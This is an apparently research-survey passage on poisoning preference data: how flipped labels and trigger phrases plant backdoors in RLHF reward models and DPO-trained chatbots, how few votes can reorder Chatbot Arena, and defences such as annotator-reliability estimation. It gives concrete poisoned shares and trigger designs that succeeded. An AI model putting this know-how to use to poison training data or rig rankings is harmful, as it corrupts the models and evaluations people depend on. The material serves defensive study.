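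The backdoor result is the most surprising from the linear point of view. Both responses in a comparison share the same prompt, so a feature that only records the trigger cancels when their features are subtracted, and no weight on it can change a preference. The fine-tuned network must have learned a feature that combines the trigger with the harmfulness of the response. If the trigger reversed every preference, accuracy on triggered prompts would fall from 73% to about 27%. With 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5% of the data), accuracy fell about two thirds of the way to that level. With 5% poisoned, it fell to 28%, an almost complete reversal. Results were similar for a 13-billion-parameter model.

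Without the trigger, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter models scored between 74.0% and 74.6%, slightly above the clean model. Rando and Tramèr's choice of which conversations to poison made no consistent difference.

Wu and colleagues' 100% success rate is their most extreme result, and it comes from a single training run because the experiment was expensive. They measured success by how often the target outscored other outcomes, and they chose the hardest targets, promoting the outcome with the lowest clean score and demoting the one with the highest. For simulated robots, promotion succeeded just over 60% of the time in one task with 5% of labels flipped, but only slightly more than 50% of the time in two others, even with 10% flipped. In Atari games, the best attack reached nearly 50% with 5% flipped. For Amazon product reviews, the success rate was 60–70% with 1% flipped and 100% with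 5%. Demotion was somewhat easier for the robots, and in one task flipping 1% of labels nearly always succeeded.

The Amazon experiment also compared a small neural network with a linear model on the same data. For complete success, the attacker needed to flip 10% of the labels against the linear model but only 5% against the network. The network fitted 100% of the clean training labels and the linear model 92%. Their accuracy on new comparisons was almost the same, at 92.3% for the network and 91.5% for the linear model. A network that can fit every honest label can probably fit most false ones too. Once it fits every label, the Bradley-Terry likelihood has no finite maximum, so the size of its rewards depends partly on when training stops.

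### From the reward model to the chatbot

A misleading reward model does its harm through the language model trained on it. Rando and Tramèr trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The backdoor appeared in the language model only when they had poisoned at least 5% of the comparisons, ten times the share that badly damaged the reward model. The threshold was about the same for both model sizes.

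They suggest that the second stage is harder to attack because the language model writes the responses and the reward model scores them, so the adversary no longer chooses or labels them. Even the 5% figure assumes that developers reuse the poisoned prompts for PPO and don't check the labels. When the attack targeted a single topic, 3% was enough, but the effect hardly spread to other topics.

Wu and colleagues needed fewer flipped labels than the backdoor attack because they only had to change the answer to one prompt, whereas the backdoor had to work on prompts the model had never seen. They randomly picked a response that a chatbot trained on clean data gave less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of the labels raised that rate to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%.

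Reward-model accuracy can poorly predict what happens in this second stage. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the randomly chosen flips left the reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons at 69.9%, the same as without an attack, but the trained chatbot's share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%. The more carefully chosen flips lowered accuracy to 69.0% but raised that share only to 9.9%.

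### Why average accuracy hardly moves

A change in accuracy reflects only the net change in correct preferences, so changes in opposite directions cancel. In the attack on answer length, the reward model favoured the longer response in 41.5% of test pairs before the attack and 50.2% after it, so at least 8.7% of pairs must have changed order. Since accuracy fell by about one point, at least 4.8% of pairs went from right to wrong and at least 3.8% from wrong to right. The clean model had misranked 30% of the pairs, so there were many errors that the attack could correct by accident.

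An attack on a narrow target can go unnoticed in test accuracy without this cancellation. If it reverses 0.3% of test pairs, accuracy falls by at most 0.3 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.9 points for the about 2,200 pairs Rando and Tramèr tested on. A backdoor is even harder to notice because ordinary test prompts don't contain the trigger.

This is consistent with a small average deviation. For a linear model with 0.3% of labels flipped, the general bound on the root-mean-square change in margin, √ε/c, is 0.22 at the highest possible curvature. If the entire change falls on 0.3% of the comparisons, each of their margins can change by 0.22/√0.003, or 4, which is more than enough to reverse a pair on which 95% of honest annotators agree. For a fine-tuned network, even the bound on the average may not hold.

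The 0.3% result also depends heavily on the data set. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the limited range of prompts and responses, which means that many identical responses recur across comparisons. A small share of all labels can then be a large share of the labels that concern the target, and the share of those labels is what matters, as it is for a linear model. If every response were unlike the others, flipping 0.3% of the labels might not work as well, because few labels would be close to the target.

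In their backdoor variant, Wang and colleagues aimed for longer answers only to questions beginning with "How", which make up less than a quarter of the data. The loss of accuracy was concentrated in those questions, where the reward model's safety accuracy fell from 71.0% to 60.2%. On all other questions it rose slightly, from 69.7% to 70.1%. A developer who tested accuracy by type of question would see the problem if "How" questions were one of the types.

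Deleting surprising labels often fails against such attacks, because a label is no longer surprising once the model has learned to predict it. Wu and colleagues tested defences that remove outliers, remove labels with a high loss, or randomize labels. None noticeably reduced the attack on the language model with 0.3% of labels flipped. On the Amazon data, with 10% flipped, the randomizing defence cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. When Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss, the share of answers longer than the clean chatbot's fell from 73% to 65%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%.

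### Larger benchmarks

These early results involved only a few language models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) attacked 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In their main experiments, they used DPO, which does not train a separate reward model, so they measured the effect on the finished language model.

The first test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with 3% of them poisoned. The adversary could add a trigger to the prompt and rewrite the preferred response to mention a brand or a political subject. The test measured how much more often the model mentioned that name when the prompt contained the trigger, compared with the same model trained on clean data. Averaged over four names, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B.

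The results also varied within a single model. The same poisoning budget made Llama-2-7B mention Tesla 4 percentage points more often and Trump 96 points more often. For Llama-3-8B, changing only the trigger's wording raised the increase for Tesla from about 5 points to 97. So a statement like "3% poisoning succeeds half the time" means little unless it specifies the target, the trigger and the model.

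Larger models were not reliably better protected either. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family, the increase fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. Without the trigger, nearly all the poisoned models stayed within two points of their clean versions.

In the second test, the adversary added a trigger to 5% of the comparisons in UltraFeedback, another public data set, and reversed their labels on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. Fu and colleagues scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. When the trigger was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty scores fell by no more than 12.

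They repeated a version of this attack on Llama-2-7B with several alternatives to DPO. One was the correction for random label flips, which had made targeted damage much worse in the linear experiment with 30% flips. Here it barely reduced the average effect, from 30.0 to 28.6 points. IPO, which limits overfitting, reduced it to 22.7.

Neural models can also extend an attack to cases that no poisoned example contains. Fu and colleagues put a year in every prompt, with 2022 or 2023 in the clean comparisons and 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned ones. Llama-3-8B then scored about 63 for helpfulness in the clean years and 27 in the poisoned ones. It scored 28 with 2026 in the prompt and 32 with 2027, while its scores for 2020 and 2021 were similar to those for the clean years. A linear model with a separate feature for each year would not have extended the attack to 2026, because no training prompt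 contained that year.

Fu and colleagues describe the effect of the poisoned share as log-linear, but their fitted equations don't support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial impact. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the equation puts the frequency of the word "Tesla" at 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% with 0.1% poison, and 0.30% with 1%. The growth becomes dramatic only at higher shares, and the equation is rough even there. It gives 6.5% at a share of 3%, where the main experiment measured an increase of about 65 points.

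Other work reports successful attacks with less poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Pathmanathan and colleagues, who embedded harmful backdoors under DPO with 0.5% poisoned preferences. Rando and Tramèr needed ten times that share with PPO. The difference may arise because DPO has no second training stage, although the two experiments differ in other ways. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a theoretical method that, given a poisoned data set, can find another that induces the same reward function with fewer flipped labels. Published experiments therefore show what share of poisoned data was sufficient, and a better attack may need less.

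The later results have widened the range of outcomes more than they have lowered the smallest poisoned share at which an attack succeeded, which was already 0.3% in Wu and colleagues' experiment. All of these figures come from models that are small by 2026 standards, and the newest models in *PoisonBench* date from 2024.

### Fraction or absolute number?

In the experiments so far, the data set stayed the same size while the poisoned share rose, so the number of poisoned examples rose too. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether the share or the number matters.

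Rando and Tramèr found that two passes of PPO training at a 3% poisoning rate produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, although the language model saw more poisoned prompts in total (twice 3% is 6%). They take this to suggest that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, and the model may learn less from repeated examples than from new ones. The comparison also concerns the PPO stage, so it provides little evidence about the reward model.

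Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the question directly, though not on preference data. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Larger models received proportionally more clean text. The attack taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

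At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A 20-fold increase in clean data had no visible effect on the attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. When the number of poisoned examples was fixed, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

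This fits the linear model, where honest data on other subjects didn't change the weight on a trigger phrase. In the fine-tuning experiments, the extra clean data were ordinary, harmless instructions. Souly and colleagues always included equal numbers of clean and poisoned harmful requests, so the poisoned share of the examples most relevant to the backdoor was 50% in every run, regardless of the data set's size.

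The results don't match linear theory exactly. Continued pretraining on clean text alone slowly weakened a poisoned model's backdoor, even though the clean text didn't contain the trigger. A network can lose an association during further training even if no new example contradicts it, and this forgetting may depend on when the poisoned examples appeared.

A fixed number of flipped labels may not be enough to attack a reward model as the dataset grows, because honest labels on the same subject usually offset them. In the example with 100 comparisons about caution, flipping 25 labels moved the weight by 1.07. If the developer collects 1,000 comparisons about caution and the adversary still flips only 25, the weight moves by 0.12. Collecting more comparisons about helpfulness instead would leave the shift at 1.07.

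Preference labels also train a model less directly than pretraining documents do. A poisoned document in the pretraining experiments averaged about 1,680 tokens and showed the model exactly what to write. A preference label records only one choice between two responses, and in RLHF it affects the language model through the reward model. The number of poisoned labels needed could therefore be much higher than 250, even if it is constant.

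A trigger in preference data is more like the cases Souly and colleagues tested, because honest comparisons almost never contain it. It is therefore plausible that the number of poisoned comparisons an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. But Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining, including Rando and Tramèr's and Fu and colleagues', didn't examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned comparisons fixed and add honest ones, first about unrelated subjects and then about the subject under attack.

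### Theory for neural Bradley-Terry models

There is a convergence theorem for clean data. Sun and colleagues consider a neural network that takes a fixed embedding of each prompt and response and outputs a reward. They measure the error by the expected log ratio of the true choice probability to the predicted one, with a cap so that a few very confident mistakes can't make it infinite. If the true reward is smooth enough, the network has a suitable size, and training gets close to the lowest possible loss, this error shrinks roughly as

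n^(−s/(s + d)), with s = (1 + α)β.

Here d is the dimension of the embedding and β measures how smooth the true probabilities are. In this theorem, α is a constant that describes another regularity condition, not the adversarial fraction.

The rate is extremely slow for language-model embeddings. With α = 1, β = 2 and d = 384 (as in the linear experiments on Stanford data), the exponent is about −0.01, so halving the bound would take about 10²⁹ times as many comparisons. Real reward models learn much faster, presumably because rewards depend on far fewer than 384 independent features, but the theorem doesn't assume this.

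Converting an error in probability into an error in margin again means dividing by the curvature, as in the linear bounds.

The theorem assumes that each label is a random draw from a Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. Hostile annotators break this assumption even if they vote independently. Suppose A is better than B by 3 and B is better than C by 3, so A is better than C by 6. If 5% of annotators always vote for the worse response, the vote shares correspond to margins of 2.25, 2.25 and 2.90. No three scores can produce these margins, because the first two add up to 4.5, not 2.90. Even with unlimited data, the network can only fit a compromise, which depends on how often annotators compare each pair.

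If the adversary instead flips labels in a finished data set, the labels are no longer independent, so the theorem's statistical argument doesn't apply. The theorem also requires training to nearly minimize the loss, but this doesn't protect the reward model, because the model with the lowest loss may be the one that best fits the false labels.

Wu and colleagues prove that if an attacker finds the best flips for promoting a target over a large enough sample of outcomes, the attack works nearly as well against new outcomes from the same distribution. The sample size they require grows with the dimension of the set of possible reward functions. The result does not establish how many flips an attack needs or how far the reward can move.

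In May 2026, Yang and colleagues still described a comprehensive theory of label-flip attacks on RLHF as an open problem. In their October 2026 paper, they noted a similar gap in robust methods against attacks designed to reach a particular policy. A bound for neural reward models would have to limit how much each comparison's gradient can change during training. It would also need a replacement for the smallest eigenvalue, because when a network has more weights than comparisons, its weights can always move in some direction without changing any prediction on the training data.

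## Public vote rankings and real annotator data

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a website where anyone can send a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The site fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model and ranks the models by score. Its operators have published many of the votes, so outsiders can add or remove some, refit the scores and see how the ranking changes. On the site's scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so a margin of 1 is about 174 points.

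### Removing a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick look for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes a ranking. They use the influence approximation to choose which votes to drop, then refit the scores without them. The refit confirms every change they report, but a smaller set might also have worked.

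They also test a second ranking that the site publishes, in which models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. The last column of the table shows how many deletions it takes to add a model to the first-place group or remove one from it.

| Leaderboard | Votes | Deletions that change the leader | Deletions that change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
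| Chatbot Arena, judged by language models | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

On Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes swaps the ranks of two versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of those versions had lost to a much weaker model. Given the two pairs of answers, GPT-5.1, a newer model, predicted that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's. The votes could still be sincere, since sincere voters sometimes prefer a weaker model's answer.

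These are worst-case deletions from real data, and nobody has shown that an attacker made them. But an attacker could get nearly the same effect by adding votes. A false loss to a weak model lowers the leader's score about as much as deleting one of its rival's real losses raises the rival's score.

### Why ranks change while scores barely move

Suppose two leading models have 5,000 votes each, with an average curvature of 0.2 per vote. A loss with a fitted probability of 10% contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.9 to the losing model's score. Deleting that loss raises the score by about 0.9/(5,000 × 0.2) = 0.0009, and deleting two such losses raises it by about 0.0018, or a third of a leaderboard point. The predicted win rate between the two leaders changes by less than 0.05 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.045, or 8 leaderboard points, so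 the two deletions change the gap by about 4% of its standard error.

The real gap on Chatbot Arena seems to have been about this small. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Deleting 1% of the votes at random should shift the gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so this result implies a gap of roughly 7% of a standard error. When they deleted 0.1%, the leader stayed first 97% of the time, which implies a gap of about 6% of a standard error. The votes gave almost no evidence about which version was better.

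Wider gaps take more deletions to close. Changing the leader took 38 deletions after all matches involving the second-placed model were removed, and 63 after all matches involving the second to fifth models were removed. In the example with 5,000 votes per model, it takes about 50 well-chosen deletions to move the gap by one standard error, and that number grows with the square root of the number of votes. If two models are so close that their gap stays within sampling error, quadrupling the votes therefore only doubles the number of deletions needed and halves the share. If the true gap is large enough to measure, the number of deletions grows in proportion to the data.

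Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, which makes near-ties at the top less likely. By the same rough calculation, 92 deletions correspond to a gap of perhaps two to four standard errors.

For a reward model, swapping the order of two nearly equal responses is usually harmless, because if their true rewards differ by 0.002, choosing the wrong one loses only 0.002. On a leaderboard, a tiny change in score can matter a great deal to the companies listed, because first place brings publicity whatever the size of the lead. The deletion results are therefore good evidence about ranks but weak evidence about how far an attack could move a reward.

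### Adding false votes

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard with 129 models and about 1.7 million past votes. They added 20,000 false votes to promote a chosen model, about 1.3% of the votes already used to fit the rankings. Voting only in matches that included the promoted model raised it by an average of 4 places. Voting in every match raised it by about 10, because false votes against its rivals also improve its rank. Even when the promoted model never appeared in the new matches, it gained 5 or 6 places.

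The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so a real attacker would have to guess them from the answers. In a smaller simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker guessed with a trained classifier. The average gain was about 5 places when the attacker had the past votes and about 3 when the attacker had only the public scores.

Most of an attacker's effort goes into waiting for matches that include the target model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports, also from simulation, that a model in 129th place with 2,443 votes needs 126 false votes to rise one place and 1,246 to rise fifty, which are 5% and 51% of its own votes. But a given model appears in only about 1% of matches, so an attacker who votes only in its matches would have to go through more than 10,000 matches to gain one place.

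Adding honest votes does little to weaken the attack. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 genuine votes alongside the false ones, the promoted model's gain shrank by about one place. Filtering helps somewhat more: discarding every vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results, cut the gain from about 10 places to 6 or 7. But this filter also discards honest votes for unlikely winners, which exaggerates the remaining margins, as trimming did for a single pair.

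Careless votes can also change ranks. Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) applies voting theory to the problem. When every pair of models is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the models by total wins, as the Borda count does in elections, and the Borda count is known to be easy to manipulate. On LMArena data, the rankings were vulnerable to strategic voting and, even without false votes, to strategic choices of which models to enter and which prompts to use. The data set was smaller than the full leaderboard, where an attacker would probably need more votes, and the main voting results assume that the attacker can identify the models.

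Min and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the threat in September 2024. They say the site already had several safeguards, including checks for bots and unusual voting patterns, and a rule that cancels votes when an answer reveals a model's name. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes logins, limits on how fast one person can vote, and better detection of malicious votes. It is probably the closest thing to a published response from the operators, because its authors include Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica, who also co-wrote the paper that introduced Chatbot Arena. None of these studies tested an attack on the live ranking.

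### Agreement and margins

To apply the earlier bounds to a real data set, a developer needs the curvature c. Agreement between annotators gives its average directly. If two annotators vote independently on the same pair, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

The average curvature is therefore half the rate at which two annotators disagree. It is 0.175 when they agree 65% of the time and 0.10 when they agree 80% of the time.

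One vote per pair is not enough to measure agreement this way, but a reward model's accuracy still gives a lower bound on it. No model can predict honest votes better than one that always picks the majority's favourite. The clean reward model in Rando and Tramèr's experiments correctly predicted 73% of held-out votes, so the majority's average share on those pairs must be at least about 73%. This is compatible with the error rates of 12–40% in the studies cited earlier.

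If the margins in that data follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their standard deviation must be at least 1.5 to give a majority share of 73%. Two annotators would then agree at least 65% of the time, and the average curvature would be at most 0.18. In the direction of the reward, where large feature differences come with large margins, the average curvature would be at most 0.09.

For a linear model with these margins and 1% of labels flipped, the general bound on predicted margins is at least 1.1. The bound for normal features is at least 0.3, about a fifth of the spread of the margins. The second bound is small enough to be useful, but only if real features are close to normal, and the Stanford data showed that they may not be.

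### How labels are divided among annotators

The published counts are mostly averages. The next table adds two crowdsourced data sets to MT-bench. In FaceAge, workers judged which of two people looked older, and in the other set, they judged which of two reading passages was harder.

| Data set | Annotators | Comparisons | Average per annotator | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | 58 | 3,355 | 58 | 6 language models |
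| FaceAge | 4,091 | 250,249 | 61 | 9,150 photographs |
| Reading passages | 624 | 11,763 | 19 | 472 passages |

The 92 votes whose deletion changes the leader on MT-bench are only 2.7% of the total, and fewer than two average annotators cast together. One annotator could have cast all 92 if the work was divided unevenly enough, but we can't tell from an average whether it was.

Suppose that one of the 58 annotators is hostile and casts 600 of the 3,355 votes, while the other 57 average about 48 each. The adversarial fraction α is 1/58, or 1.7%, but the corrupted fraction ε is 600/3,355, or 17.9%. If the hostile annotator's votes are spread evenly over the pairs and always go to the worse model, the reversal threshold for a single pair gives the damage:

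| Hostile annotator's votes | Share of annotators | Share of votes | Reverses pairs on which the better model honestly wins up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 50.9% |
| 600 | 1.7% | 17.9% | 60.9% |
| 600, of which the developer keeps 100 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 51.8% |

The 600 votes can reverse gaps of up to 77 leaderboard points, compared with 6 for an average contributor's votes. A cap of 100 votes per account removes most of this difference, but one person could get around it by splitting the votes across six accounts.

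### Learning who is reliable

Records of who cast each vote can help to identify hostile annotators, because their answers tend to conflict with other people's on many pairs. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate item rewards and worker reliability together. Worker s prefers A to B with probability

σ( βₛ · (r(A) − r(B)) ),

where βₛ is that worker's reliability. It runs from 1 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry annotator, through 0 for a coin-tosser, to −1 for an inverter.

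Their algorithm, BoRaEM, alternates between two estimates:

1. Given the current rewards, it scores each worker. Someone who usually picks the item with the higher reward gets a positive reliability, and someone who usually picks the lower one gets a negative reliability.
2. Given the reliabilities, it updates the rewards by solving a system of linear equations. Votes from workers near zero hardly count, and votes from workers with negative reliability count in reverse.

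On the original data, the gain in accuracy over the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit was small. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that a method orders correctly, according to people's actual ages or standard reading levels.

| Method | FaceAge | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| CrowdBT, an earlier method with worker reliability | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% |

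Earlier cleaning partly explains the FaceAge result. The data set's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions about people with large age differences.

To test robustness, Shejole and colleagues added artificial workers to these data sets, up to 44.4% of all workers. Some answered at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some gave inverted or misleading answers. Each had the same expected number of comparisons as a real worker, so α and ε were about equal. On FaceAge, BoRaEM and two related methods ranked best throughout, while the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry and Rank Centrality fell substantially. The share of artificial workers stayed below one half, the limit for any method without outside information.

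Inverters are much easier to tell from honest workers when each worker gives more answers. Suppose an honest worker picks the better item 73% of the time and an inverter 27% of the time. With 61 answers each, the honest worker picks it about 45 times and the inverter about 16, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so they are easy to distinguish. With five answers each, about one worker in eight looks more like the other type. In simulations without adversaries, Shejole and colleagues found that ordinary Bradley-Terry did better than the reliability methods when data were scarce, because it has fewer quantities to estimate.

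The convergence theorem doesn't cover data sets like these. It requires the number of comparisons to be on the order of the number of workers times the number of items, which for FaceAge is 37 million, about 150 times the actual number. The version with explicit constants also limits rewards to between −0.1 and 0.1, so the best item could beat the worst at most 55% of the time.

A selective adversary would be much harder to catch than an inverter. Someone who gives 58 honest answers and 3 false ones can lower their count of correct choices by at most 3, which is less than the usual variation. BoRaEM would therefore give that person nearly full weight, even on the 3 false answers. An annotator who is honest about helpfulness and lies only about drug doses could do this at any scale, because the method assigns each worker a single reliability rather than one per subject. The experiments did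 not include such an adversary.

Methods that ignore annotator identity need the corruption to be sparse in some other way. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) repairs a table of pairwise win rates between responses by assuming that an adversary has altered only a few entries for each response. For Bradley-Terry data, its guarantee allows fewer than one altered pair per 1,024 responses, so with 1,000 responses it allows none. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover hostile voters who take part in every comparison, because they alter the whole table.

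### Disagreement is not hostility

A low reliability score doesn't prove that an annotator is hostile. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested common ways of filtering annotators on subjective tasks and found that they often remove people who merely disagree. The risk of removing such people is low when annotators judge ages or reading levels, which have a reference answer, but much higher when they judge tone, politics or how cautious an answer should be.

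Suppose 80% of annotators prefer concise answers by a margin of 1 and the other 20% sincerely prefer detailed ones by the same margin. The pooled fit favours concise answers by 0.57. A method that learns reliabilities could give the minority a reliability score of −1, count their votes in reverse and return a margin of 1. This would be the right correction if the 20% were inverters, who would cast identical votes, but here it counts sincere votes as support for the answers those annotators dislike.

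For the same reason, nobody can infer the adversarial fraction α from an agreement rate. No estimate of α appears to have been published for any data set used to train a language model's reward model. The values of 1%, 5% and 10% used in calculations and experiments are assumptions. The simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena also don't measure how many of its real votes are dishonest.

Developers can use account records to calculate the largest share of labels that any one account supplied, both overall and on each subject. They can also have several people judge a random sample of pairs to estimate agreement and curvature. Developers don't usually publish these measurements, which would show how much damage a single hostile account could do but wouldn't reveal whether such an account exists.
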